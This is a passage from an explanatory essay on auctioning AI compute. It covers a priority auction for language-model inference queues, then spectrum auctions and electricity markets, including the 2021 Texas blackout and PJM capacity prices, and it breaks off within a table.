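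If the auction had ignored the groups, the $8 lawyer would have gone first and total willingness to pay would have been $10.50 instead of $9. Harris and colleagues prove that grouping never reduces the total by more than half the maximum. Reversing any grouped order changes each request's priority, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, so that the totals for the two orders add up to the sum of all bids. At least one of the orders must therefore reach half that sum, and no order can exceed the full sum.

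Grouping also makes your place depend partly on who shares your text. The $1 bid holds the other lawyer back, and someone who bids nothing can move up by sharing a document with a high bidder. Many groups would probably each come from a single company, whose app attaches the same instructions to every request.

### What each place costs

Harris and colleagues use the payments of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction to make honest bidding worthwhile. To calculate a user's payment, they set that user's bid to zero, find the best order for the others, and compare the others' total value in that order with their total value in the actual order. The user pays the difference.

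Suppose three unrelated requests bid $9, $6 and $3. They get priorities of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Bid | Priority | Value of the place | Others' total if this bid were zero | Others' actual total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 1 | $9 | $7.50 | $3 | $4.50 |
| $6 | 0.5 | $3 | $10.50 | $9 | $1.50 |
| $3 | 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 | $0 |

If the top bidder had bid zero, the $6 request would have gone first and the $3 request second, for a total value of $6 + $1.50 = $7.50. With the top bidder first, the $6 request goes second and yields $3, and the $3 request yields nothing. The top bidder therefore costs the others $4.50, pays that amount, and has a net gain of $4.50.

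Bidding less would not help. With a bid of $5, the same user would come second and pay $1.50 for a place worth $4.50, a gain of only $3. Overbidding would not help either. If the $3 bidder bid $7 to get second place, they would pay $3 for a place worth $1.50.

These payments bear on Zuckerberg's promise of the lowest price possible. Each user pays only for the delay they cause, but Harris and colleagues point out that, under an earlier theorem, this rule earns the seller at least as much as any other truthful payment rule that produces the same order and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. The seller could give every user an equal rebate without changing anyone's reason to bid honestly, although people might then submit pointless requests to collect it. Charging for priority also earns the seller nothing when there is no queue, so the seller has a reason to let some queues form.

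### What the experiments measured

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one H100, an Nvidia data center chip, running a model with 32 billion parameters. They filled a queue with 1,024 requests from standard test material, including questions about shared articles and the records of coding agents. They simulated the users, who bid exactly what their requests were worth to them, and drew those values from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large.

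The auction raised total willingness to pay by 12% to 18.6% compared with a queue that grouped requests in the same way but ignored bids. Cache use and average waiting time hardly changed. The gain depended on having a large batch to reorder. In one test, it was 12% with all 1,024 requests together but only 1% in batches of 32.

The gain reached about 100% when only one group of requests with the same opening text had bids above zero. In a queue that ignores bids, such a group is in the middle on average, so moving it to the front doubles the value of its place. Harris and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since most users might never bid for priority.

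They also tried ordering requests by bid alone, without keeping groups together. Total willingness to pay was higher than under the auction, which reached only about 80% of it. But the machine kept discarding work it could have reused. When the requests shared long articles, the average wait for the first token rose from 46 seconds to 559.

The experiments show that an auction can run on real hardware without slowing it down. The size of the gain is less informative, because it depends on invented values and grew when a few of them were much larger than the rest. Harris and colleagues measure "welfare" as total willingness to pay, so the gain would be the same whether a few very high bids came from urgent requests or from rich users.

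Every request in the batch eventually gets an answer, but bids do not affect which requests enter the batch. If demand exceeds capacity all afternoon, the company needs another rule to choose which requests get in, and that choice could matter more to the father than his place in line.

### Bidding on a budget

Truthful bidding is the best strategy in any single round, but most users have many requests and limited money. Someone who bids each request's full value may spend their whole budget on minor requests in the morning and have nothing left for an urgent one in the evening. Harris and colleagues therefore designed a program that bids on a user's behalf.

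The user tells the program what each request is worth and how much it can spend overall. The program works out a target for spending per round and multiplies all the user's values by the same factor. After a round that costs more than the target, it lowers the factor, and after a cheaper round it raises the factor again, up to a maximum of 1. In symbols, it bids

v / (1 + μ)

where v is the value of the request and μ (the Greek letter mu) rises as the budget gets tighter. This has the same form as b/λ, so a tight budget lowers bids in the same way that poverty does.

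For example, a student's request is worth $10 to her, but her program multiplies values by 0.3, so it bids $3. A company with plenty of money bids the full $5 its request is worth. If these are the only two requests in the queue, the company goes first, and the request served first is worth $5 instead of $10.

Harris and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. When requests are unrelated, the auction achieves a share of the maximum total at least equal to the smallest scaling factor divided by the largest. In this example, that share is 0.3 divided by 1, or 30%, because the company can overtake the student only by bidding at least $3, so its request must be worth at least $3, compared with her $10. If every program scales by the same factor, the order doesn't change and nothing is lost. For grouped requests, the relevant factors are averages over each group, so differences within a group can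 cancel out.

In a simulation of 60 rounds, half the users had a spending target of half what they would have spent by bidding truthfully, and the auction still achieved 91% to 93% of the maximum on average. These budget differences were fairly mild. If the student's program had to scale its bids by 0.01 while the company bid in full, the auction would be guaranteed to achieve only 1% of the maximum, although the actual loss would usually be much smaller than in the worst case.

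The guarantee also covers only part of the effect of unequal money. It takes the dollar values that users enter as given, and those values already reflect what a dollar is worth to each user. Even if Ana's program had enough budget to bid her full $198, she would still wait behind Ben. Better software wouldn't help her much either. Harris and colleagues show that, in a stable market, their program's average shortfall per round against the best possible bids shrinks toward zero over time, so its results become close to the best that the user's budget allows.

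### What sellers gain

A company could also vary prices without holding an auction. Zhu models a provider that sells immediate answers at a fixed price and sells spare capacity to customers with flexible deadlines at a spot price. The provider can change the spot price every 15 minutes. In the simple version of the model, the most profitable spot price is halfway between the price of an immediate answer and the full cost of serving the flexible request. That cost includes what the provider could have earned by using the same chips for something else.

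If an immediate answer costs $10 and spare capacity costs the provider almost nothing, the spot price is about $5, the same as today's half-price tiers. If the chips are busy and the provider's cost rises to $6, the spot price rises to $8. Zhu assumes that no other seller competes with the provider's spare capacity, so in both cases the provider charges well above its cost. Competing sellers would push the price down toward cost.

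Flexible pricing that responds to scarcity can still benefit both buyers and the provider, even if the price isn't the lowest possible. Zhu simulated a week with 512 chips and three models, including a surge in demand and a power restriction. Compared with fixed half-price discounts, flexible pricing raised profit by 7.4%, the provider served more flexible work, and its spot customers were better off overall.

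The price of a token also matters less if the seller controls how many tokens a task takes. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer, for instance by reasoning for longer. In their example, two providers each charge 25% more than their costs, and a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The better provider can spend $0.25 to answer with 70% accuracy, or $1 to answer with 90% accuracy.

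The cheaper answer is worth $1.40 to the user and costs the provider $0.25, so together they gain $1.15. The more expensive answer is worth $1.80 and costs $1, so together they gain only $0.80. But the provider sells the expensive answer, because it earns about 6 cents on the cheaper one and 25 cents on the expensive one, and its rival is so much worse that the user will choose the better provider either way. In experiments with twelve small open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that this kind of market was up to 19% inefficient, although they had to assume the profit margin and the value of accuracy.

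One proposal is a reverse second-price auction, in which providers compete for each user's task. Each provider offers a quality and a price, and the best combination wins. The user pays an amount that leaves them as well off as the second-best offer would have. This makes it most profitable for each provider to choose the amount of computation that maximizes the combined gain to the user and itself.

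In the example, the better provider would now give the cheaper answer. Its rival's best offer would leave the user $0.50 ahead, so the user would pay $0.90 for an answer worth $1.40. The joint gain would rise from $0.80 in the original market to $1.15, but the user's share would fall from $0.55 to $0.50, so the provider would get more than the whole increase. Stronger competitors would leave the user with more. An auction that picks the best use of compute may not give buyers the lowest cost, and in Meta's proposal the same company would sell the tokens and build the agent that uses them.

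### A market for clusters of chips

A more ambitious plan would let many sellers and buyers trade compute in one place. In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a partnership to develop a financial market for compute. Auctionomics is an auction design firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics. OneChronos runs an auction-based market for US stocks.

The market would use combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on combinations of items. Salmon (2025) explains in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that a buyer might want an uninterrupted block of time on the newest chips but accept more hours on older ones at a slightly lower price. The auction would look for the best allocation across all the bids. In the Mithril example, it could compare the $63 bid for three machines with the $52 that separate bidders would pay for them, and give all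 three to the bidder who needs them together.

The designers first had to define a standard unit to sell. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that buyers tend to think in tokens, while sellers think in clusters of chips available for certain periods. Milgrom would not describe the unit in detail, and OneChronos declined to name any businesses that had signed up. In September 2025, Salmon wrote that the two companies were hinting at an imminent launch but had given no date. It is unclear whether the market has opened since.

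Other companies are pursuing similar ideas. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held a GPU auction earlier in 2025. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reported in August that the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data planned to start trading compute futures on October 5. Futures protect buyers and sellers from later price changes by fixing a price in advance, but they do not determine whose request a model answers first.

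Auctionomics argues that the ability to resell spare capacity every day could help startups and universities get compute. Salmon also welcomes hedge funds that don't intend to use the compute, because they would take on risk and make it easier for others to trade. But a hedge fund bids based on what it expects someone else to pay later. The father with the ill daughter would probably not bid in such a market. An AI company would buy the compute and bid based on what it expected to earn from customers like him.

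## Spectrum auctions and what firms' bids stand for

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters and other radio users share. Nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so governments usually license a band of frequencies in an area to a single user. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences and has sold many of them by auction since 1994. The father and the translator bid for themselves, but most bidders for spectrum are phone companies, which base their bids on what they expect to earn from customers. A company's bid can therefore differ from what its customers would want it to bid.

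### Hearings, lotteries and Coase's proposal

From 1927, rival applicants for a licence argued at comparative hearings over who would best serve the public interest. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the hearings as slow and expensive. When several applicants had equally good claims, the public interest standard gave the FCC no way to choose.

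In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase proposed using prices to allocate radio frequencies instead of leaving the choice to the FCC. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he questioned why the FCC should decide whether a frequency goes to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a film studio that wants to reach its stars. He thought prices would be especially useful because the possible uses were so varied. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies here, since each firm has a good idea of what a channel would earn it.

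Regulators believed that the scarcity of frequencies made government control unavoidable. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) recounts Coase's reply that land and labour are scarce too, yet people buy and sell them. When Coase testified at the FCC, a commissioner began by asking whether this was all a big joke. But station owners were already selling their licences along with their stations. If the government wanted educational programmes, it could attach that condition to a licence and accept a lower price.

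Congress authorised lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them to assign about 1,400 licences for mobile phone service. Hazlett (1998) reports in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, many of them prepared by "application mills" that supplied the required engineering and financial documents. He estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion applying. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars. Resale could still move a licence to the company willing to pay most, but the gain went to the lottery winner instead of the public. Congress allowed auctions in 1993.

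### Selling many licences at once

The FCC had to sell licences that affected one another's value. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from a licence for either the north or the south of a state, but $30 million from both, because one network could serve the whole state. If the FCC sold the north first, the company would hesitate to bid more than $10 million without knowing whether it would win the south.

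In the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which the FCC adopted in 1994, bidding opens on all the licences together. After each round, bidders can raise their offers or switch to cheaper licences. Bidding closes only when nobody makes a new bid on any licence. Activity rules require bidders to keep bidding on a minimum amount of spectrum, which stops them from waiting until the end to reveal their interest.

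The company can now pursue both halves and watch the combined price. But a rival could still take the south after the company has bid $14 million for the north, leaving the company with a licence worth $10 million. Bids on packages would remove this risk, but the FCC feared that such a complex auction would break down. The FCC's first auction sold ten paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds.

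The incentive auction of 2016 and 2017 had two sides, because television stations already held the frequencies that mobile companies wanted. The FCC offered stations falling prices to go off the air, share a channel or move to a different band, and each station could drop out when the price became too low. Mobile companies then bid for the frequencies this would free. When their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it planned to clear and ran both sides again.

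The final round of this process raised $19.8 billion and moved a band of frequencies 84 megahertz wide out of television. About $10 billion of the money went to the stations that gave up frequencies, whereas Ana gets no compensation when Ben outbids her. Viewers who lost a channel also received nothing, and they took no part in the bidding.

### Evidence from the early auctions

The FCC told Congress in the 1990s that auctions took an average of 233 days, compared with 720 for hearings and 412 for lotteries. The agency was assessing its own programme and comparing different kinds of licences, but the gap is large. The Government Accountability Office later also found auctions faster, cheaper and more transparent, RCR Wireless News reported.

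It is harder to establish whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most. Bazelon and colleagues looked for indirect signs. If bidders move toward bargains, similar licences should sell for similar prices. The five largest nationwide paging licences each sold for $80 million. In the first auction of broadband mobile licences (the A and B blocks), the prices of the two licences in a region differed by no more than one bid step in 42 of 48 regions. Companies also assembled sensible groups of licences, and few had resold any by 1997.

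But licences in that auction cost $1.05 per person per megahertz in Chicago and $0.56 in New York. Bazelon and colleagues thought the gap was too large for differences between customers to explain. They also acknowledged that favourable assessments relied as much on expert opinion as on rigorous analysis. Still, the evidence suggests that the early auctions were reasonably good at finding the companies willing to pay most, and better than a lottery would have been.

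### An incumbent's reason to bid

A company that can provide a better service at lower cost expects more profit, so it can bid more for a spectrum licence. Bazelon and colleagues note that awarding it the licence benefits consumers if the companies will compete to sell the service. Without that competition, a company may expect a high profit because it can charge high prices.

Suppose one phone company serves a town, and the FCC auctions a second licence there. The town has 12,000 potential subscribers, whose willingness to pay for a month of service is spread evenly between zero and $12. Ignoring costs, the incumbent earns most by charging $6, which attracts 6,000 subscribers. Now suppose an entrant wins the second licence, and each company chooses how many people to serve, taking the other's number as given. Each then serves 4,000 people at a price of $4.

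| Each month | Incumbent wins | Entrant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6 | $4 |
| Subscribers | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Companies' combined profit | $36,000 | $32,000 |
| Subscribers' gain after paying | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | $54,000 | $64,000 |

The entrant would earn $16,000 a month, so it would bid at most that much for a month's use of the licence. The incumbent would bid up to $20,000, because losing the auction would cut its profit from $36,000 to $16,000. The incumbent therefore wins and pays $16,000. In this example it doesn't need the new frequencies and can leave them idle. Subscribers would together have been $14,000 better off if the entrant had won, but they had no bid.

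Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a general formula for the incumbent's highest bid:

V = π₂ + (M + 1)(π₁ − π₂)

Here M is the number of licences the incumbent already has, π₁ is the profit per licence if it remains a monopoly, and π₂ is the profit per licence if an entrant joins. In the town, M is 1, π₁ is $18,000 and π₂ is $16,000, which gives $20,000. All else equal, an incumbent with more licences will pay more to keep a rival out, because it has more profit to protect.

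The auction in this example passes the first test, since the licence goes to the bidder willing to pay most. But giving the licence to the entrant would have produced more total value, measured by willingness to pay across the town, including subscribers. This would be true even if everyone in the town had the same income. Unequal incomes add a second distortion. A company can charge more where people have more money, so it has more reason to bid for a licence in a rich suburb than in a poor one whose residents would benefit just as much.

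### Spectrum caps and the supply of licences

A spectrum cap limits how much spectrum one company can hold in an area. In the town, a cap of one licence would keep the incumbent out of the auction. If several similar entrants competed, they would bid the price up to $16,000, so the government would lose no revenue. Cramton and colleagues show that excluding an incumbent can even raise revenue when entering an auction is costly, because entrants that expect to lose would otherwise not enter.

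Before its first broadband auctions, the FCC capped the spectrum each company could hold in a region at 45 megahertz. Existing mobile companies had 25 megahertz in their own regions, so they could not add a 30-megahertz licence there. By the late 1990s, the FCC reported that markets with more than three-quarters of the US population had at least five competing mobile phone companies.

Caps can also keep spectrum from the company that would use it best. If a second network cost the entrant $12,000 a month to run, the entrant would still have $4,000 left to bid, and subscribers would gain from its arrival. But the total would fall to $52,000, slightly less than under the monopoly. Regulators may fail to preserve the competition they create. The FCC limited each satellite radio company to one of the two licences for sale, and later allowed the two winners to merge.

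More supply can reduce the incumbent's advantage without a cap. If two extra licences were for sale in the town, the incumbent would have to pay about $32,000 to keep both from entrants. That would leave it with $4,000 a month, less than the $9,000 it could earn competing with two rivals. Cramton and colleagues suggest that releasing more spectrum sooner may be the most important thing a government can do for competition.

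### Revenue and consumer benefit

Governments like auctions that raise a lot of money, but scarcity and monopoly both push bids up. *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2009) examined mobile phone markets in 28 countries between 1999 and 2003. It found that prices were lower where companies had more spectrum and where markets were more competitive, and used these relationships to simulate the effects of different policies.

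Britain's 2000 auction of 140 megahertz raised about $34 billion. This was mostly a transfer from phone companies to the government. A common estimate is that each dollar raised this way avoids 33 cents of economic harm from taxes, so the benefit to society was about $11 billion. Hazlett and Muñoz estimated that putting the same amount of spectrum to use would lower the price of a call from about 27 to 23.5 cents a minute and benefit consumers by about $39 billion in the long run.

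Belgium and Greece set high minimum prices for spectrum licences in 2001, and each country sold three licences and left a fourth unsold. Raising the same revenue through taxes would have caused perhaps $136 million of economic harm in Belgium and $145 million in Greece. If a new company had used the fourth licence, consumers would have gained an estimated $2.2 billion in Belgium and $3.0 billion in Greece. If the three existing companies had shared the frequencies instead, the estimated gains would still have been $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion. A compute seller that leaves chips idle to keep the price up could do similar damage on a smaller scale.

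These figures come from simulations, and the model's short sample could not capture all the effects of new networks. But the estimates for Belgium and Greece would have to be about ten times too high for the minimum prices to be worthwhile. The consumer gains are sums of willingness to pay, so they do not measure well-being.

### Credits, loans and the NextWave default

The 1993 law told the FCC to give small businesses, rural phone companies, and firms owned by women or members of minority groups an opportunity to win licences, because Congress thought these firms had too little access to capital. Without enough capital, a small firm may be unable to bid what a licence is worth to it. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision, the FCC limited its special incentives to small businesses.

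One such incentive is a bidding credit, a discount on a winning bid. With a 25% credit, the entrant in the town could bid up to $21,333 and still pay no more than $16,000, so it would beat the incumbent. With a 15% credit, it could bid only up to $18,824, so the incumbent would still win but would pay that amount instead of $16,000. A small credit may raise revenue without helping the entrant win.

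When several bidders have the same credit, they can bid prices up enough to cancel the discount. Cramton and colleagues report that in one paging auction, licences with a 25% credit cost slightly more than those without, even after the discount. RCR Wireless News' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* says that 484 of the first 608 licence winners belonged to the groups the law had singled out. But Cramton and colleagues conclude that credits for small businesses had no major effect on competition after the auctions.

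The FCC went further in its C-block auction, which ended in 1996. It admitted only firms with annual revenue under $125 million and assets under $500 million. Winners paid 10% down and the rest over ten years, at interest rates well below what banks would have charged. Bids averaged $1.35 per person per megahertz, compared with $0.51 in the A and B blocks. Bazelon and colleagues attribute between one-third and two-thirds of the difference to the payment terms.

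The terms encouraged firms to gamble, because a winner could raise the money to pay if licences rose in value and default if they fell, losing little of its own money. The three largest bidders declared bankruptcy, including NextWave, which had bid $4.2 billion. The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not take them back for non-payment during bankruptcy. NextWave returned most of them in a settlement and sold the rest to Verizon for $3 billion.

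Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that the idle C-block frequencies cost consumers $67 billion between 1997 and 2003. The loans loosened the firms' budget limits but also made their bids less informative, because a bid shows what a licence is worth to a firm only if the firm expects to pay it.

### DISH's partners and the 2026 auction

Credits also give large companies a reason to bid through small ones. In an auction of AWS-3 mobile frequencies that began in 2014, two firms called Northstar and SNR claimed credits worth $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH owned 85% of each. In 2015 the FCC refused the credits because it found that DISH controlled both firms. The firms argued that the FCC had approved similar arrangements before.

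A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that the FCC could treat DISH as controlling the two firms, but said they should have had a chance to change their agreements. The FCC refused the credits again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. The firms had paid full price for some licences and defaulted on others, whose frequencies returned to the FCC.

The FCC could not resell the licences quickly because its auction authority lapsed in 2023, and it held no spectrum auction in 2025. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that Congress authorised the resale as an exception and has since restored the FCC's general authority. The June 2026 auction raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). DISH's owner, EchoStar, owed nothing more for the defaults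 because the bids exceeded $2.9 billion, as Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold* explains.

Verizon bid $3.16 billion for 82 licences, T-Mobile $278 million for 102 and AT&T $121 million for ten, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. Together they won 194 of the 200 licences and accounted for 99.7% of the money. The FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026) shows that two small businesses won one licence each, and their credits totalled only $541,250.

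This concentration doesn't prove that the auction allocated the licences badly. All three companies already used these bands, so they could probably use more of the same frequencies at low cost. They may also have wanted to keep the licences from competitors. The bids alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

The FCC must sell at least another 800 megahertz of spectrum by 2034, and Inside Towers reports that its next large auction is due in June 2027. In *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that these auctions should aim for efficient wireless markets rather than maximum revenue.

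### Uses that do not have to win an auction

Wi-Fi routers, cordless phones and garage-door openers use unlicensed bands, which are open without bidding to anyone whose equipment is approved and stays within power limits. Bazelon and colleagues point out that it would be very costly for the users of these devices to organise and buy frequencies together. Millions of people might each value a band at a few dollars and still lose it to one phone company that bids less than the band is worth to them combined.

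Some scholars want unlicensed sharing to replace most exclusive licences, because modern devices can avoid interfering with one another. Hazlett and colleagues disagree, arguing that regulators still ration unlicensed bands through technical rules, without prices to guide how much spectrum each use gets. They also note that phone companies pay billions for exclusive licences when they could use unlicensed bands for free. These payments are good evidence that exclusive rights matter for wide-area mobile networks, but they provide little information about the value of home Wi-Fi, for which nobody submits a bid.

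Regulators therefore have to judge how much to reserve. Blackman (2026) reports in *Spectrum supercycle* that the British regulator is trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in one of the bands both want. According to an FCC document, the US Congress extended auctions to commercial broadcasting in 1997 but exempted certain public safety services and noncommercial educational and public broadcasters. As a result, a school's station does not have to outbid a commercial one that can sell advertising.

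Governments can also attach duties to the licences they auction. The FCC required winners of the A and B blocks to offer service to one-third of the people in their area within five years and two-thirds within ten. Companies bid less for a licence with costly duties, so the public pays for the extra coverage through lower revenue, as Coase had proposed for programming. But a population target lets a company serve dense cities first and leave remote areas until last.

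In 2008, the FCC attached an open-access condition to one group of licences and planned to drop the condition and hold a new auction if bids fell short of $4.64 billion. Cramton and colleagues note that the FCC did not invite separate bids with and without the condition, so the auction could not show how much revenue the condition cost.

### Firms that bid for compute by the hour

An AI company that rents chips is in a similar position to a phone company, and it too may bid more if winning would leave a rival short of compute.

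Keeping rivals out should be harder with compute sold by the hour than with spectrum. FCC licences last for years, and holders can usually renew them without another auction. A company that wanted to deprive a rival of hourly compute would have to outbid it every hour at every provider. Unlike spectrum, compute can also become more plentiful as owners build more data centers. The risk of exclusion is greater with multi-year contracts for the largest clusters, which few sellers can supply.

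A cap on how much each customer can buy would solve only part of the problem, because the seller may also be a competitor. The FCC doesn't run a phone network, and the 1993 law barred it from making revenue its main goal. Meta needs the same chips for its own products, and could keep compute from a rival by excluding it from the auction, without outbidding anyone.

Small firms could pay for compute in advance, an hour at a time, which would prevent a default like NextWave's. Fronts would be harder to stop, because the FCC and the courts spent about seven years on two firms with links to DISH, while a compute seller might have to check thousands of discounted accounts that could be running jobs for somebody else. Mistakes would also be harder to correct through resale, since the winner of a licence can sell it years later but nobody can resell an hour of compute once it has passed.

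Spectrum auctions offer little guidance on what happens when individuals bid against firms. A phone company bids with the money it expects from thousands of customers, who don't have to bid themselves. Regulators have never asked the father to bid against a phone company for his home Wi-Fi. In a compute auction open to everyone, he could face companies like this with only his own $12.

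## Electricity markets and the limits set on price

Electricity markets are a close precedent for auctioning compute. Electricity is expensive to store, supply at any moment is nearly fixed, and wholesale prices can change every few minutes. Households, hospitals and AI companies draw on the same supply, so one group's demand affects what the others pay.

### One price for every generator

Most wholesale electricity markets use a uniform-price auction. Each power station offers to produce a certain amount at a certain price. The grid operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough electricity to meet demand. Each of those stations then receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

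Suppose a region has four generators. Their capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), and they sell electricity by the megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly what an average American home uses in five weeks.

| | Capacity | Offer per MWh | Output if demand is 400 MW | Output if demand is 550 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 100 MW | $0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Nuclear | 200 MW | $10 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Gas | 200 MW | $40 | 100 MW | 200 MW |
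| Oil | 100 MW | $150 | 0 | 50 MW |
| Price for all | | | $40 | $150 |

When demand is 400 MW, the operator pays the wind farm $40, although it would have accepted $0. Because every station gets the same price, a small generator does best by offering its true cost. If the operator instead paid each station its own offer, the wind farm would try to guess the clearing price and ask for slightly less. If it guessed too high, it would sit idle while the gas plant burned fuel.

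A large seller may earn more by holding back supply. If one company owned both the nuclear and the gas plant and offered all its power at cost, it would earn $6,000 an hour above its costs. If it held back 150 MW of gas, the oil plant would set the price at $150 and the company would earn $33,500. Operators therefore check for market power and limit what large sellers can ask.

The last column shows what happens if a data center that needs 150 MW connects to the grid. It pays $22,500 an hour, which more than covers the $11,500 of extra generating costs. But the price rises for everyone, so existing customers pay $60,000 an hour instead of $16,000. The extra $44,000 goes to the generators as profit. The auction is still working properly, since it uses the cheapest stations available.

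Prices also differ by place when power lines are full. Suppose demand is 400 MW again, with 300 MW of it in a city where the only local generator is the oil plant. If the line from the countryside can carry only 250 MW, the oil plant has to produce the other 50 MW, and the city's price is $150. The countryside can still meet its own demand with gas at $40. Another megawatt of line capacity would save the $110 difference each hour. Investors can use this difference to decide where to build, but it also means a poor household in the city faces a higher wholesale price than a rich one outside it.

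There is good evidence that these markets lower costs. US regions adopted them at different times between 1999 and 2012, which let the economist Steve Cicala compare generating costs with and without them. He estimated in 2022 that markets cut costs by about 5%, because regions traded more power and ran expensive plants less often. PJM (2026), which operates the largest US grid, says its own regional grid and markets save $5 billion a year.

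These savings come from ranking sellers. The operator compares the cost of burning gas with the cost of burning oil, and who owns the plants makes little difference. Zuckerberg's auction would rank buyers, whose bids depend on how much money they have. The success of electricity markets therefore supports his proposal less than it might seem to.

### Pricing a blackout for households

Most households pay a fixed rate per unit and never see the wholesale price. If demand in the example reached 650 MW, the four generators could supply only 600 MW. Households would have no reason to use less, so the operator would have to cut some customers off.

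To decide how much to spend on preventing blackouts, planners estimate the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of supply. If a backup plant costs $100,000 a year per megawatt and would prevent ten hours of blackouts a year, it is worth building when the value of lost load is above $10,000 per MWh.

Planners can estimate this value by asking people in surveys what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what they would accept to put up with one. The second answer is usually much higher. They can also look at what people spend on backup generators, or how large a discount a factory requires to accept interruptions. A third method is to divide a firm's output by the electricity it uses. For households, planners using this method value the leisure lost in a blackout, often at the person's hourly wage.

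All of these methods give more weight to people with higher incomes. Suppose an outage would hurt Ana and Ben equally, each as much as losing 0.1% of their income. Ana, who earns $10,000 a year, would pay about $10 to avoid it, while Ben, who earns $100,000, would pay about $100. If Ana loses 5 kilowatt-hours and Ben loses 10, her value of lost load is $2,000 per MWh and his is $10,000. Ben would pay ten times as much as Ana in total but only five times as much per unit, because he uses more electricity.

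Their average is about $7,300, so the backup plant would not be worth building, though it would just break even in a town full of people like Ben. But a planner who uses one average for everyone values Ana's electricity as much as Ben's. With separate figures, the planner would cut off Ana's street first.

Many US planners rely mainly on an engineering standard instead. PJM tries to buy enough capacity that supply should fall short only once in ten years, and it applies that standard to every customer regardless of what they would pay.

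### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The state does not pay power stations for being available, so they have to recover much of their investment in the few hours when power is scarce and expensive. In 2021, the price cap was $9,000 per MWh, which was also the official value of lost load. The average price in 2020 was under $30.

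A winter storm in February 2021 froze power stations, gas wells and pipelines while people were turning up their heating. Early on February 15, ERCOT ordered local utilities to start cutting off customers. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days.

The market's software at first treated the ordered blackouts as a fall in demand, and the price dropped to about $1,200 at times. The state's utility commission thought it absurd for prices to fall during a blackout and ordered ERCOT to set them at the $9,000 cap. ERCOT kept them there until the morning of February 19, more than a day after the ordered blackouts had ended. The high price gave generators a strong incentive to run, but it couldn't restore the gas supply from frozen wells.

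The price also did not determine who kept their electricity. ERCOT assigned each utility a share of the cuts based on its share of peak demand, and the utilities chose which circuits to switch off. They tried to spare circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites. Some nearly empty office towers stayed lit because they shared those circuits, while families elsewhere had no heat. The utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but the cuts were so deep that many could not. Households that lost power could not bid to get it back, even if they would have paid $9 per kilowatt-hour.

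The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from exposure to cold. Estimates based on deaths above normal for the time of year are several times higher. A value of lost load based on ordinary outages is a poor measure of the harm from a blackout like this one, in which people lost heat for three freezing days rather than television for an hour. The harm per megawatt-hour grows as the house gets colder.

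A few households did face the market price. A company called Griddy charged about 29,000 customers the wholesale rate plus $9.99 a month. This was usually cheap, but at the price cap, a home that used 50 kilowatt-hours in a day would pay $450. Some customers who had kept their power received bills for thousands of dollars. Griddy went bankrupt, a settlement cancelled its customers' unpaid bills, and the legislature banned wholesale plans for households.

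The commission lowered the cap to $5,000 from January 2022. It also made prices start rising sooner when reserves run low, partly to make up for the income that generators would lose under the lower cap.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM serves more than 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington DC. Unlike Texas, it pays power stations in advance to be available. In its capacity auctions, owners of power stations offer to be available for a year, and customers offer to cut their use on request. A plant that commits 100 MW at $325 per megawatt-day earns about $11.9 million for the year, plus what it earns from selling electricity.

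PJM forecasts demand and draws up a demand curve for all consumers, who do not bid in these auctions themselves. A new data center therefore affects the price as soon as its utility adds it to the forecast.

The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024. Prices were much higher in the next four auctions, and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists them along with the totals.

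| Auction | Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
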